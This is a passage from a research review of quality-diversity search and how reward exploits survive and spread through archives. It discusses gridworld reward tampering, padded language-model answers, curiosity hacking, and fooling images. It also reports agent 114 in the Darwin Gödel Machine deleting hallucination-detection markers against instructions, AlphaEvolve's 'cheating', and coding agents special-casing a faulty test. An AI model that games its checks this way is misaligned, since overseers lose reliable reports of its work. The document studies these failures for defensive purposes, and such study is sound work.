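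The generic measure was the agent's full sequence of 100 moves, which requires no knowledge of the task. A grid with 100 dimensions would be far too large for MAP-Elites, so its grid used the number of moves in each direction, with each count divided into ten intervals. This gives 10,000 cells, but fewer than 800 can ever be filled because the four counts always add up to 100.

NEAT lost its honest solutions in Rocks and Diamonds, where the best safety score in its population fell to 0 as rewards rose. NEAT protects networks with unusual structures, but many different networks can produce the same behaviour, so this did not preserve unusual behaviour, and the highest-scoring agents all ended up tampering.

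With the task-specific measure, both quality-diversity algorithms kept an honest agent with the optimal safety score of 93 in all ten runs. But their average safety score fell throughout the search, and most of their final agents were exploits with high rewards and low safety scores.

The table gives the best safety score in the final population of the median run.

| Task | Algorithm | Task-specific measure | Generic measure |
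|---|---|---|---|
| Rocks and Diamonds | Novelty search | 93 | 0 |
| | Novelty search with local competition | 93 | 93 |
| | MAP-Elites | 93 | 93 |
| Tomato Watering | Novelty search | 11.2 | 8.9 |
| | Novelty search with local competition | 13.2 | 8.3 |
| | MAP-Elites | 13.5 | 11.7 |

The two generic scores of 93 do not show the decline that occurred during the runs. Both quality-diversity algorithms found the best honest solution early, but some runs later lost it, and tampering spread through the populations. The average safety score fell to almost −100 under novelty search with local competition and to about −50 under MAP-Elites. With only ten runs, the difference between the two kinds of measure was not statistically significant for either algorithm.

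In Tomato Watering, safety stayed low throughout the search under the generic measures, and all three algorithms did significantly worse than they did under the task-specific measures. Novelty search with local competition did worst. In all ten runs, every agent in its final population was tampering.

The Tomato Watering scores probably overstate how well the agents do, because plants dry out at random and each score is the highest in a whole population. This winner's curse, which also produces lucky elites, may exaggerate the benefit of the task-specific measure for MAP-Elites, which held many more agents with that measure and so had more chances of a lucky score.

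### What an exploit loses by changing cells

These results make more sense if one asks how much reward an exploit would lose by moving into an honest solution's cell. Let $s$ be the exploit's score, $h_c$ the best honest score in cell $c$, and $\kappa_c$ the score the exploit would lose by changing enough to land there. The honest solution is safe from that exploit if

$$s - \kappa_c < h_c.$$

In Rocks and Diamonds, the best exploit scores 300 and the best honest agent scores 93, so the honest agent keeps its cell only if an exploit would lose more than 207 points by entering it. The task-specific measure achieves this because the honest cell requires the diamond to finish in the goal and the rocks outside it. Reversing the sign of the reward for rocks gains nothing while no rocks are in the goal, and reversing it for diamonds makes the agent lose points instead of gaining them. An agent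 could in principle hold rocks in the goal for a while and push them out before the end, but no run lost its honest optimum this way.

The generic measure offers weaker protection because it doesn't record where the rocks end up. It did fairly well in Rocks and Diamonds, probably because the honest behaviour is so short. A score of 93 out of 100 steps means the diamond reached the goal within about eight moves. After that, the agent can make any moves that don't disturb the diamond or rocks, so honest agents can fill cells with many different combinations of moves. A tampering agent needs a longer and more exact sequence. The search has to discover a suitable sequence for each cell, and it finds more of them the longer it runs.

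In Tomato Watering, an agent using an exploit can change its sequence of moves and lose almost no reward. It can take different routes to the tampering square and then stay there by walking into a wall. The generic measure counts these as different behaviours even though the result is the same. By contrast, watering well takes the whole episode, and the agent has to respond to plants that dry out unpredictably.

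The task-specific measure for Tomato Watering worked better, but it included the number of plants watered, which is close to what the designers wanted. An agent that waters many plants has little time left to stand on the tampering square, so honest agents are more likely to fill the cells for high counts. Nilsen and colleagues acknowledge that this measure may be unrealistically task-specific. A designer who can count watered plants reliably already has a good part of the missing safety score.

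Even a good diversity measure can preserve only the solutions that the search finds. Nilsen and colleagues suggest that honest agents were held back in Tomato Watering because a simple agent could earn the maximum reward by tampering, which left little pressure to evolve the more capable agents that watering requires. The best safety scores stopped improving in all their algorithms, including those with task-specific diversity measures.

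A diversity measure can preserve an honest solution but leave it heavily outnumbered. In Rocks and Diamonds, the task-specific measure was better than the generic one at preserving an honest solution, but a smaller share of the archive was honest. MAP-Elites had more agents with very low safety scores under the task-specific measure, some close to −300. This is because the task-specific grid has a cell for every arrangement of rocks and diamond, and the agent has done the task in only a few of those arrangements.

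### From tampering agents to learned judges

The gridworld results support one part of the case for quality-diversity search. When the highest scores are wrong, an archive can preserve a good solution that selection for score alone discards. It is less certain how far this applies to learned judges, because the reward in these tasks was a fixed rule that the agent could tamper with. The designers planted the exploits and knew what an honest solution looked like when they chose the diversity measure. A reward model may have many unknown errors, and nobody can choose a measure to separate honest solutions from exploits they have not imagined. Nilsen and colleagues describe the tasks as minimal safety checks.

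Someone also has to find the honest agent, as the hidden safety score did in the experiments, and the reward is no help with that. If an archive holds $N$ solutions, $k$ of them honest, and someone checks them in random order, the expected number of checks before finding an honest one is

$$\frac{N+1}{k+1}.$$

Finding an honest solution among 1,000 elites by checking them in random order takes an average of about 500 checks if one is honest and 91 if ten are. This may be manageable for short essays but not for trials on a real robot.

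A meaningful diversity measure reduces this work considerably. Someone who sorts agents by the final positions of the diamond and rocks can go straight to the cells where the diamond is in the goal and the rocks are not. Counts of upward and leftward moves don't show where to look. The task-specific measure therefore both protected the honest solution and made it easy to find.

Both benefits depend on the measure being accurate. Nilsen and colleagues warn of "behaviour tampering", in which an agent that can alter its reward also alters the record of its behaviour. Such an agent could place itself in the honest solution's cell and replace that solution by having a higher reward. They leave this problem to future work, but simpler ways of exploiting a diversity measure have already appeared in language models.

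### Padding a correct answer

*Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, whose padded answers illustrated earlier that a diversity reward can be exploited, did not use an archive. The paper's method has the model write several answers to each prompt, usually four, and adds a reward for how much they differ to the reward for their quality. A separate network turns each answer into a vector that represents its meaning. If $L$ is the matrix of similarities between these vectors, the diversity reward is based on

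$$\log\det(L + I),$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The determinant is larger when the vectors point in more independent directions.

The paper uses this formula because a simpler one, the average distance between pairs of answers, is easy to exploit. Suppose the four answers are two pairs of duplicates, and the vectors of one pair point in the opposite direction to those of the other. Their average cosine distance (one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors) is 1.33. Four answers with vectors at right angles average only 1, although they express four ideas instead of two. The determinant ranks the two sets correctly, giving 16 for the four different answers and 5 for the two pairs.

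A test with city recommendations showed the same weakness in practice. After training on quality alone, a model recommended Tokyo 97 times out of 100. With an added reward for average distance, it recommended four cities, but New Orleans and Asheville made up 85 of the 100 recommendations. When the determinant replaced average distance, the model recommended eleven cities, although Budapest still accounted for 45 of the recommendations.

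The better formula did not prevent the padding. In one example, the model correctly worked out that a girl had 110 coins, then added a multiple-choice question about the last digits of powers of five. The addition changed the response's vector without lowering the reward for correctness.

The attempted fix multiplied the diversity reward by the similarity between the prompt and the response, which served as a measure of relevance. The model then exploited that measure too. It correctly calculated that a man called Bobby spent five hours on lunches and breaks, then added a new problem about how long Bobby should walk his dog.

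The reward model stopped the padding by penalizing extra text, which in the terms used above means $\kappa_c > 0$. But this protection depends on the quality of the reward model, and a judge biased toward long answers might even have rewarded the padding.

Padding would work differently in an archive, where diversity isn't rewarded and only determines which cell a solution enters. If padding can change a solution's cell without lowering its score, copies of one correct answer could fill the archive, which would be wasteful but fairly harmless. But if an exploit can be padded in the same way, its copies could replace lower-scoring honest solutions in any cell. A diversity measure therefore protects honest solutions only if exploits can't change their measured diversity without lowering their scores.

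### Rewards for novelty and the noisy television

A search for novelty can also reward things that are new but worthless. The standard example in reinforcement learning is the noisy television. A curious agent receives a reward whenever it fails to predict what it will see next, on the assumption that surprises are worth exploring. If a television shows random images, the agent can never predict them, so it can earn this reward indefinitely by watching.

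*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) built this thought experiment in a simulated maze with nine rooms. An agent rewarded only for reaching the goal, in the room furthest from its starting point, never found it. With an added reward for curiosity, the agent usually learned to reach the goal every time. The experimenters then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel. Learning slowed drastically, although the agent sometimes still learned to reach the goal in long runs. The curiosity reward thus helped the agent find a hard-to-reach goal, but it also gave the agent something new to exploit.

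*BAMDP Shaping* (2024) describes watching the television as reward hacking, since the agent maximises its reward without gaining useful information. It also explains why changing the definition of novelty may only change where the problem appears. An agent rewarded for finding images that look new would soon stop watching a television that repeated a few pictures, but it could still get stuck in front of one that kept showing new ones. It might also neglect places that look familiar but behave in unfamiliar ways.

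An archive has a similar weakness when it keeps solutions that got lucky. As *Empirical analysis of PGA-MAP-Elites for Neuroevolution in Uncertain Domains* points out, luck can make a solution look more novel as well as better, so the archive may appear to cover more behaviours than it does.

Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, still describe the noisy television as an open problem. Their method rewards the agent for improvements in its predictions instead of for surprise. If $\varepsilon$ is the logarithm of the prediction error, the reward at update $\tau$ is

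$$r = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\varepsilon^{(\tau-1)}\bigr] - \varepsilon^{(\tau)},$$

which is the expected error before the latest update minus the error after it. In an unexplored corridor, the error falls as the agent learns, so the reward is positive. In front of random images the error stays high, so the average reward is close to zero. Hou and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions about the noise, that the reward is zero exactly when the agent has learned nothing. Their agent explored more of a noisy 3D maze than agents using earlier methods, and scored higher in noisy Atari games.

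Learning progress rules out noise, but many things that an agent can learn are still not worth learning.

### A language model as the judge of interest

*OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent that keeps learning to arrange silverware in slightly different ways. Each arrangement is new and learnable, so the agent makes progress forever without acquiring a useful range of skills. The paper argues that formulas for novelty, diversity and interest generally have this problem. A search that optimises such a formula tends to find results that satisfy it but miss its purpose. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

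OMNI instead uses a language model to judge which tasks are interesting. People often write about what they find interesting or boring, and a model trained on that writing may have learned to tell the difference well enough to be useful. OMNI gives the model a list of tasks that an agent already does well, then asks which other tasks would be interesting to learn next. The agent trains mainly on tasks where it is making progress, and OMNI multiplies the chance of choosing a task by 0.001 if the model classifies it as boring.

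They tested this in Crafter, a two-dimensional game resembling Minecraft. They mixed 15 interesting tasks, such as collecting wood or making a pickaxe, with 90 boring variations, such as collecting wood a specified number of times, and 1,023 tasks that the agent always failed. A task counts as learned if the agent succeeds at least 20 per cent of the time. The figures are medians over ten runs.

| How the agent's tasks were chosen | Tasks learned | Interesting tasks learned, out of 15 | Average success on interesting tasks |
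|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 | 10% |
| By learning progress | 55 | 9 | 52% |
| By learning progress and a language model (OMNI) | 82 | 14 | 78% |

OMNI learned more tasks of every kind, including boring ones. It did almost as well as a version that replaced the language model with the researchers' own rules for what counted as interesting. The advantage held when the boring tasks were combinations of interesting ones, or the same tasks reworded. In BabyAI, a grid world with 1,364 tasks, OMNI learned eight, and learning progress alone learned four.

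These results show that a language model can detect repetition that a simple formula misses, but not that it resists exploitation. The researchers fixed the list of tasks in advance, so the search did not generate tasks to get favourable judgements from the model. They also designed the boring tasks to be boring. The language model is itself a learned judge, so a search that optimised for its judgements of what is interesting could exploit its errors, just as other searches exploit errors in quality scores. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* found that GPT-4o-mini roughly agreed with human raters about variety on 18 prompts, but such agreement does not rule out errors that a search could exploit.

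*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) gives the language model more freedom. The model invents a task, then writes the code for the simulated world and the reward. In a separate query, a language model compares the task with the most similar ones in an archive and rejects it if it isn't interestingly new. An agent then trains on the accepted task, and the archive records both successes and failures.

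This kind of check puts less pressure on the judge than choosing the highest score does. Suppose half of all proposed tasks are dull, and the judge accepts 10 per cent of the dull ones and 90 per cent of the interesting ones. Dull tasks will make up 10 per cent of those accepted, whether the system proposes a hundred or a million. If the system kept only the highest-scoring task, a longer search would increasingly favour tasks that the judge overrated. But the share of dull tasks stays at 10 per cent only if the mix of proposals doesn't change. In OMNI-EPIC, the language model uses tasks from the archive as examples for new ones, so a dull task that passes the check can lead to more like it.

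## How an exploit spreads from cell to cell

The earlier estimates of how many cells exploits would hold treated every candidate as an independent draw. But in MAP-Elites, an exploit that wins a cell becomes a parent like any other elite, and its offspring can win other cells.

### Goal switching

A goal switch happens when the offspring of one cell's elite becomes the elite of another cell. *AI-GAs* (2019) calls this an essential component of quality-diversity algorithms. A cell may be stuck with a mediocre kind of solution until a better kind arrives from another cell. The paper compares this to the four-legged body plan, which evolved and then spread rapidly into many niches.

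Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune tested the idea in 2015 with a system they called an Innovation Engine, which combined MAP-Elites with a neural network trained to recognise 1,000 kinds of object. Each kind of object had its own cell, and a picture's score in that cell was the network's confidence that the picture showed the object. As *Exploring Definitions of Quality and Diversity in Sonic Measurement Spaces* (2025) points out, one classifier supplied both the cells and the scores. They compared this search with evolution aimed at a single kind of object. According to *AI-GAs*, goal switching was essential for escaping local optima.

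Goal switches, in which the offspring of one class's champion becomes the champion of another class, made up 17.9 per cent of new champions in the original experiment. *Cultivating Open-Earedness with Sound Objects discovered by Open-Ended Evolutionary Systems* (2024) repeated the experiment with synthesised sounds and a sound classifier. In an average run, each class had 34.3 new champions, and 21.7 of them (63.2 per cent) came from goal switches. This frequent switching did not clearly produce better scores. Separate searches for ten of the classes scored about as well as the archive, although their results varied a lot and their sounds had more complex genomes.

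In ordinary MAP-Elites, a child can enter only one cell, but an Innovation Engine scores each child for every class, so one child can displace several champions. *Many-objective Optimization via Voting for Elites* (2023) describes such offspring as "constantly goal-switching". Lehman, Risi and Clune used the same design in *Creative Generation of 3D Objects with Deep Learning and Innovation Engines*, and chose parents more often from cells whose champions had successful offspring. Each cell had a counter, starting at 10, that set how often its champion became a parent. The counter fell by one whenever the champion's child won no cell and returned to 10 whenever the child displaced another champion.

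This saves effort on unproductive cells, but it would also help an exploit spread. After nine failures in a row, an honest champion would be a tenth as likely to reproduce as an exploit whose latest child had taken another cell.

### Portable exploits and exploits tied to a cell

Goal switching spreads exploits the same way it spreads good ideas, because the algorithm compares only scores. The 17.9 and 63.2 per cent figures include every switch that raised the classifier's confidence, whether or not the picture or sound improved.

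How far an exploit can spread depends on what it needs to work. An exploit is portable if it raises the score in any cell, as the keyword-filled preamble does for both history and science essays. Other exploits, such as the rock switch in Rocks and Diamonds, raise the score only in certain cells.

An exploit of an image classifier can often spread to other cells, but it may have to change first. A standard classifier's confidences add up to 100 per cent across all classes, so a picture that scores 90 per cent as a starfish cannot score more than 10 per cent as anything else. It has to change before it can take another class's cell if the champion there already scores well. A small change may be enough if the classes are related. The fooling images that Nguyen and colleagues evolved looked similar in related classes. Early in a run, when most champions still have low confidence, one unchanged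 picture can hold several cells.

### A simple model of spread

Suppose an archive has 100 full cells, one of which holds a portable exploit that outscores every honest solution. Each elite is equally likely to be the next parent. If the parent is an exploit, the child has a 10 per cent chance of keeping the exploit and landing in a random cell. Otherwise the archive does not change.

Let $x$ be the share of cells that exploits hold, $C$ the number of cells and $a$ the 10 per cent chance. For another cell to fall, the parent must be an exploit (probability $x$), the child must keep it ($a$), and the child must land in an honest cell ($1-x$). Each such event adds $1/C$ to the share, so the average growth per evaluation is

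$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \frac{a}{C}\,x(1-x).$$

The same equation describes an infection spreading through a well-mixed population in which nobody recovers. Starting from one exploited cell, the number of evaluations needed to reach share $x$ is

$$t = \frac{C}{a}\left[\ln(C-1) + \ln\frac{x}{1-x}\right].$$

The table compares this with the earlier model, in which one candidate in a thousand is an exploit and candidates are independent.

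| Cells held by exploits | Evaluations if exploits spread by copying | Evaluations if each exploit arises independently |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,400 | 10,500 |
| 50 | 4,600 | 69,000 |
| 90 | 6,800 | 230,000 |
| 99 | 9,200 | 460,000 |

Copying fills half the archive about 15 times as fast and 99 cells about 50 times as fast. The counts in the copying column begin after the exploit has won its first cell. Finding that first exploit would take about 1,000 more evaluations on average, at a rate of one in a thousand.

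An exploit spreads slowly at first. It takes about 1,000 evaluations to reach a second cell, but once exploits fill half the archive, they spread to another cell about every 40 evaluations. Someone who inspects the archive early may therefore see a single odd elite and dismiss it. The formula ignores chance delays in the first few copies, which raise the average time to reach 50 cells from 4,600 evaluations to about 5,200.

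The times depend heavily on the assumptions. If the chance of passing on the exploit is 1 per cent instead of 10, the spread takes ten times as long. An exploit that works in only 20 of the 100 cells takes about 14,700 evaluations to occupy ten of them.

How fast an exploit spreads also depends on where the children land. Small changes to a solution often produce small changes in behaviour, so many children will land near their parents. Suppose the 100 cells form a ring and a child that keeps the exploit can reach only the two cells next to its parent's. Only exploits at the ends of the stretch they occupy can then take new cells, so the stretch grows at a constant rate. Covering half the ring takes 49,000 evaluations, and covering 99 cells takes 98,000. That is over ten times as long as with random landing, but still faster than independent discovery when covering 90 cells or more.

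### Agents that rewrite themselves

Many evolutionary searches over programs now use language models to write the variations, and this may make exploits easier to pass on. A random change often breaks the exploit a program relies on, whereas a language model can identify the part that works and keep it.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of search to coding agents, which are language models with tools for reading, writing and running code. The search starts with one agent, which modifies its own code, and a benchmark of programming tasks scores the new version. The archive keeps every agent that runs and can still edit code, without dividing them into cells. The search is more likely to choose parents with high scores and few existing children.

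After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, had risen from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent. The archive helped, since a version that always modified its latest agent did worse. The 24th agent introduced a tool that replaces one exact piece of text in a file instead of overwriting the whole file, and this led to what Zhang and colleagues call an explosion of later innovations. A successful exploit could spread through descendants in the same way.

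The main gains do not seem to come from exploits. Zhang and colleagues took the best agent from the SWE-bench run and tested it on Polyglot, a benchmark the run had not used. The agent scored 28.9 per cent, compared with 14.2 per cent for the original agent. A trick specific to SWE-bench's tests would not have worked on Polyglot.

In a separate experiment, the search did find an exploit. The underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes wrote an imaginary tool call and its result as plain text instead of using the tool. To fix this, Zhang and colleagues ran the search for 150 rounds and scored each agent from 0 to 2 on three tasks. Their evaluator was a program, not a learned judge. The agent's code inserted special markers whenever the agent used a tool, and the evaluator counted a hallucination if those markers appeared in the model's own text.

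Agent 114 earned a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications in its line of descent. It had removed the markers used to detect hallucinations, despite an instruction to leave them alone, so the hallucinations continued undetected. Agent 96 had the second-highest score, 1.67, and made real progress on the problem. Its line had improved its logging before trying several remedies. A search that returned only the top scorer would have returned the exploit, but the archive returned both agents because a high-scoring agent cannot displace another agent there.

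The stored lineage made the exploit easy to explain, because comparing agent 114's code with its parent's showed the deleted markers. The case shows that an archive can hold an exploit and an honest alternative side by side. Zhang and colleagues do not discuss whether agent 114 had offspring that inherited the change, so the case does not show how far the exploit spread. Agent 114's perfect score would have made it a likely parent. The rule against parents with many children would have slowed the spread, but each child that kept the exploit would have started with no children of its own, so the rule would not yet have held it back.

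They had also hidden the hallucination check's code from the agents, and found that gaming was more frequent when the code was visible. Hiding it did not prevent gaming entirely, as agent 114 shows.

A successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, gives ancestry a larger role. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes it as guiding its search by the productivity of a whole clade, meaning an agent and all its descendants. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a theorem that, under reasonable assumptions, knowing the true value of this measure would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine, a theoretical AI that changes itself only after proving that the change is beneficial. In practice, the system has to estimate productivity from benchmark results. An exploit would raise a clade's estimate much more if descendants inherited it than if they usually lost it, and the search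 would then put more effort into that clade.

### AlphaEvolve and its verifiers

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses language models to rewrite programs and an automatic evaluator to score them. It stores the programs in a database inspired by MAP-Elites and by island models, which divide a population into groups that evolve mostly apart. Stored programs serve as examples for the next rewrite.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) applied AlphaEvolve to many mathematical problems and reported a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited loopholes in the evaluator instead of solving the problem. Some of these evaluators were ordinary programs. A problem might require a function to be positive everywhere, but a program can only check it at a finite number of points. The function $\cos(2\pi x)$ would pass a check at every whole number, where it equals 1, although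 it falls to −1 halfway between them. Other evaluators relied on learned judges, which were cheap language models that gave unreliable answers.

The study's conclusions emphasize the design of the verifier and do not trace any one loophole through the database. The verifier is a sensible place to intervene because the same one scores every program in a run. Correcting it closes the loophole for all lineages at once, but the stored programs also need to be re-scored. Otherwise an old exploit keeps the score it got from the faulty verifier, and new programs scored by the corrected one have to beat it.

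*Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) shows how a programmed checker can leave less room for exploits. In its introductory example, the evolving program proposes only the centres of circles. The checker rejects malformed proposals, calculates the radius itself and returns it as the score. The program can't raise its score by reporting a false radius, so an exploit would need an error in the checker's geometry. The paper still relies on mathematicians to design scores that "genuinely reflect the intended mathematics". An essay grader can't use this method because an essay has no equivalent of the radius to calculate.

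### Cheating among networked agents

Experiments on agents that read one another's work measure spread more directly. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them using a single OpenAI model. Each agent received a programming problem, and the evaluator was a program with a known fault. One visible test expected the wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions told agents not to tailor their code to the tests and to report any task they could not complete as specified. An agent cheated if it got past the faulty test anyway, for example by returning the expected wrong answer for that one input.

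Only 7 per cent of agents cheated when working alone. In teams that shared a record of submissions, 94 per cent of agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted then cheated themselves, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. Models differed greatly, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the previous round's code from six neighbours, but not whether it had passed. Of the planted agents, one cheated in every round and 64 submitted honest code. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheats rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, and the rest 2 per cent of the time. When the honest agents posted warnings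 about the faulty test, cheating reached only 12 per cent.

When the networks moved on to a second problem, the cheating stopped and all 3,055 agents followed the rule. This resembles an exploit tied to one cell, since code that returns a particular wrong answer is useless for another problem. However, the tendency to cheat sometimes did carry over. In another experiment, agents worked on two problems in one conversation. Of those who had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70 per cent cheated on the second, compared with 32 per cent of those who had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 per cent.

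The rates from Vaid's network can't serve as estimates of $a$ in the model above, because a network of agents differs from an archive. Exploits spread through MAP-Elites because they outscore the elites they are compared with, whereas Vaid's agents chose whether to imitate what they saw. Vaid's agents also all worked on the same problem, while an archive's cells hold different kinds of solution.

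In MAP-Elites, a losing candidate disappears and leaves no offspring. In one of Vaid's experiments, however, rejected code stayed in the shared record. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw the rejected code went on to cheat. Rejecting an exploit may therefore not stop it from spreading in archives that show a language model earlier failures as well as successes, as OMNI-EPIC does.

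### Isolation and ancestry

Separating parts of an archive can limit how far an exploit spreads. Suppose the 100 cells of the earlier model form ten islands of ten cells each, and children always stay on their parent's island. The exploit occupies nine of its island's ten cells after about 4,400 evaluations, but it can't spread to the other 90 cells, although other exploits can still arise there independently.

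Most island models allow some migration. If islands exchange their highest-scoring solutions, an exploit is likely to be among the first to spread. It would spread more slowly if migrants were chosen at random. Vaid compared clustered networks, where an agent's neighbours are also one another's neighbours, with randomly linked networks. Cheating reached 26 per cent in the clustered networks and 34 per cent in the random ones. The difference is in the expected direction, but the experiment had little power to detect it.

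Isolation also blocks useful goal switches. If nearly two-thirds of new champions come from other cells, as in the sound experiments, an archive that prevents such moves loses its main source of improvement. The loss may be small where separate searches do just as well, as they did for the ten sound classes, but in that case the archive already had little advantage over them.

An exploit becomes easier to find when it spreads by copying. If half of 100 cells hold copies of one exploit, someone who checks five elites at random has a 97 per cent chance of finding one. If only one cell is exploited, the chance is 5 per cent. The copies also share an ancestor, so someone with a record of each elite's parents can trace any copy back to the change that introduced the exploit, and from there find every other elite that might have inherited it. Exploits that arise independently have no such link,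 so each must be found separately.

Finding the first exploit still requires a check from outside the judge. Each descendant then needs its own check, because some may have lost the exploit. Repairing the archive is harder than tracing the exploit through it. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps its earlier agents and a complete record of their changes, so researchers can return to a version that predates the exploit. MAP-Elites, however, discards a legitimate elite as soon as an exploit outscores it, so removing the exploit leaves an empty cell unless the search saved the solution it replaced.

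## Image classifiers as judges

An archive can fill with exploits even when nobody is looking for them. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) used MAP-Elites with an image classifier as the judge, hoping to evolve recognisable pictures of 1,000 kinds of object. The classifier gave many of the results near-perfect scores, but people saw most of them as abstract patterns or static.

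### An archive of unrecognisable pictures

The judge was AlexNet, a neural network trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million examples to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. The search worked like the Innovation Engine, with one cell for each class and AlexNet's confidence as the score.

Nguyen and colleagues compared two ways of encoding a picture. The direct encoding starts from random static and stores three numbers for each pixel (hue, saturation and brightness), which mutate independently. The indirect encoding stores a small compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), which takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour. A small change to this network can alter the whole picture, so the results tend to be regular. For example, passing the horizontal coordinate through a bell curve makes the left and right halves mirror each other.

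CPPNs can produce recognisable pictures. Visitors to the website Picbreeder evolve CPPN pictures by choosing the ones they like, and AlexNet's label for the result often fits the name the visitor gave it. The encoding therefore allowed pictures that people would also recognise as the labelled object.

| Pictures | Generations of evolution | AlexNet's median confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved, direct encoding | 20,000 | 21.59% |
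| Evolved, CPPN encoding | 5,000 | 88.11% |
| Real photographs, all | – | 60.3% |
| Real photographs that AlexNet labels correctly | – | 86.7% |

The direct encoding did poorly in most classes, but in 45 of them it produced static that AlexNet classified with at least 99 per cent confidence. The CPPN encoding did much better, and its typical champion scored slightly higher than a typical correctly labelled photograph. Many champions reached 99.99 per cent, which leaves almost no room for a picture that really shows the class to score higher and replace them. Both encodings also produced unrecognisable pictures for every digit that a smaller network, trained on the standard MNIST collection of handwritten digits, classified with 99.99 per cent confidence.

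Some of the evolved pictures, including a chain-link fence, a bagel and a strawberry, do resemble their class once you know the label. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* tested 200 people on 48 of the pictures and found that they could anticipate the classifier's answers when picking AlexNet's label from two options. A reply, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found the agreement weak and close to chance after controlling for details such as which alternative labels people saw. Even if the first result holds, choosing between two labels is much easier than identifying a picture unprompted.

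Whether the pictures exploit the classifier also depends on what the designer wants. Nguyen and colleagues entered a selection of the pictures in a juried student exhibition, where the selection won an award and went on display in the university's art museum. The classifier might have been a reasonable judge for a designer who wanted striking images.

### Why the pictures were so varied

The pictures in the archive varied enormously. They could have been 1,000 near-copies of one picture, since earlier research had shown that an imperceptible change to a photograph can switch a classifier's label from one class to another.

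Nguyen and colleagues explain this by noting that a picture can raise AlexNet's confidence with just a feature that sets its class apart from the other 999. The winning starfish image had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, the baseball had red stitching on white, and the remote control had a grid of buttons. Because these features differ between classes, a different exploit won in each cell. Repeating a feature also helped, and confidence often fell a little when the researchers erased some of the copies.

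Related classes shared exploits. In one run, similar pictures won the cells for three kinds of lizard, and another design won the cells for three kinds of toy dog. The classes within each group have features in common, and many of the champions also shared ancestors. A separate run found different designs for the same classes, so AlexNet could be fooled in more than one way for each class. Counting exploited cells therefore overstates how many kinds of exploit a run finds, and a single run misses some of the kinds that exist.

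Dogs and cats were harder to fake, and Nguyen and colleagues offer two possible explanations. ImageNet contains many breeds, so AlexNet may have seen more images of these animals and learned them better. Or the search may have struggled to find an image that scored high for one breed and low for all the others, which is necessary because the confidences add up to 100 per cent.

### Evolving one class at a time

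Nguyen and colleagues also state, without showing the data, that evolution aimed at a single class gave the same results as MAP-Elites. If so, keeping an archive neither caused the exploits nor protected any class from them. The archive did increase the number of exploits per run, from one to as many as 1,000.

They did publish pictures from another single-objective method, gradient ascent, which repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction that most increases the classifier's confidence in one class. Starting from the average ImageNet photograph, it reached 99.99 per cent confidence with mostly unrecognisable pictures. This supports the claim that the problem does not depend on an archive.

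The archive was unlikely to preserve recognisable pictures because the classifier supplied both the scores and the cells. There was no separate measure, like the final positions of the rocks and diamond in the gridworld, to put a fake starfish and a recognisable one in different cells.

### Other networks and retraining

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether a second network would detect the exploits. When they trained two ImageNet networks of the same design from different random starting points, 64.4 per cent of the pictures evolved for one got the same label from the other. The share was much lower between different designs: AlexNet gave the same label to 20.7 per cent of the pictures evolved for GoogLeNet, a more accurate network, and GoogLeNet did so for 17.3 per cent of those evolved for AlexNet.

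A second network of a different design would reject about four in five fakes. It would also reject many real photographs, because AlexNet mislabels roughly 43 per cent of them. The 17 to 21 per cent of fakes it would still accept is far above the 0.1 per cent expected from random guessing among 1,000 classes.

The protection was weaker when the search used all the judges' scores. Nguyen and colleagues averaged the confidence of three networks (AlexNet, GoogLeNet and CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet) and evolved pictures to maximise that average. After 4,000 generations, 231 of the 1,000 classes had fooling pictures with an average confidence of at least 90 per cent, which requires at least 70 per cent from every network. The median over all classes was 65.2 per cent. Another judge is thus more useful as a check kept out of the search than as part of the score.

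They also collected pictures that had fooled a network, added them to the training data as a new "fooling images" class, trained a new network on the enlarged set and evolved pictures against it.

Retraining networks on fooling pictures did not protect them on MNIST. By the 15th network, fooling pictures made up a quarter of the training data, but that network still classified newly evolved ones as digits with a median confidence of 99.15 per cent. The median had dipped to around 75 per cent in two earlier rounds and then recovered.

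On ImageNet, one round of retraining cut the median from 88.1 to 11.7 per cent. The retraining used 9,000 fooling pictures, about seven times the number of examples in an ordinary class, and did not work without that imbalance. Accuracy on real photographs stayed the same.

However, the retrained network had partly learned to recognise the style of CPPN pictures. Nguyen and colleagues showed it 70 recognisable pictures from Picbreeder, and it put 45 of them in the fooling class. A search that used this network as its judge would have been less likely than before to keep a good CPPN picture. The network's lower confidence in the champions is therefore not evidence that the archive had improved.

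### What classifiers leave out

Nguyen and colleagues' main explanation is that these networks are discriminative models. Such a model learns $p(y \mid X)$, the probability of a label $y$ given a picture $X$. In effect, it divides all possible pictures into regions, one for each class. Photographs of starfish occupy only a small part of the starfish region. A picture elsewhere in that region but far from its boundaries can get a high score without resembling a photograph.

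A generative model instead learns the joint probability

$$p(y, X) = p(y \mid X)\,p(X),$$

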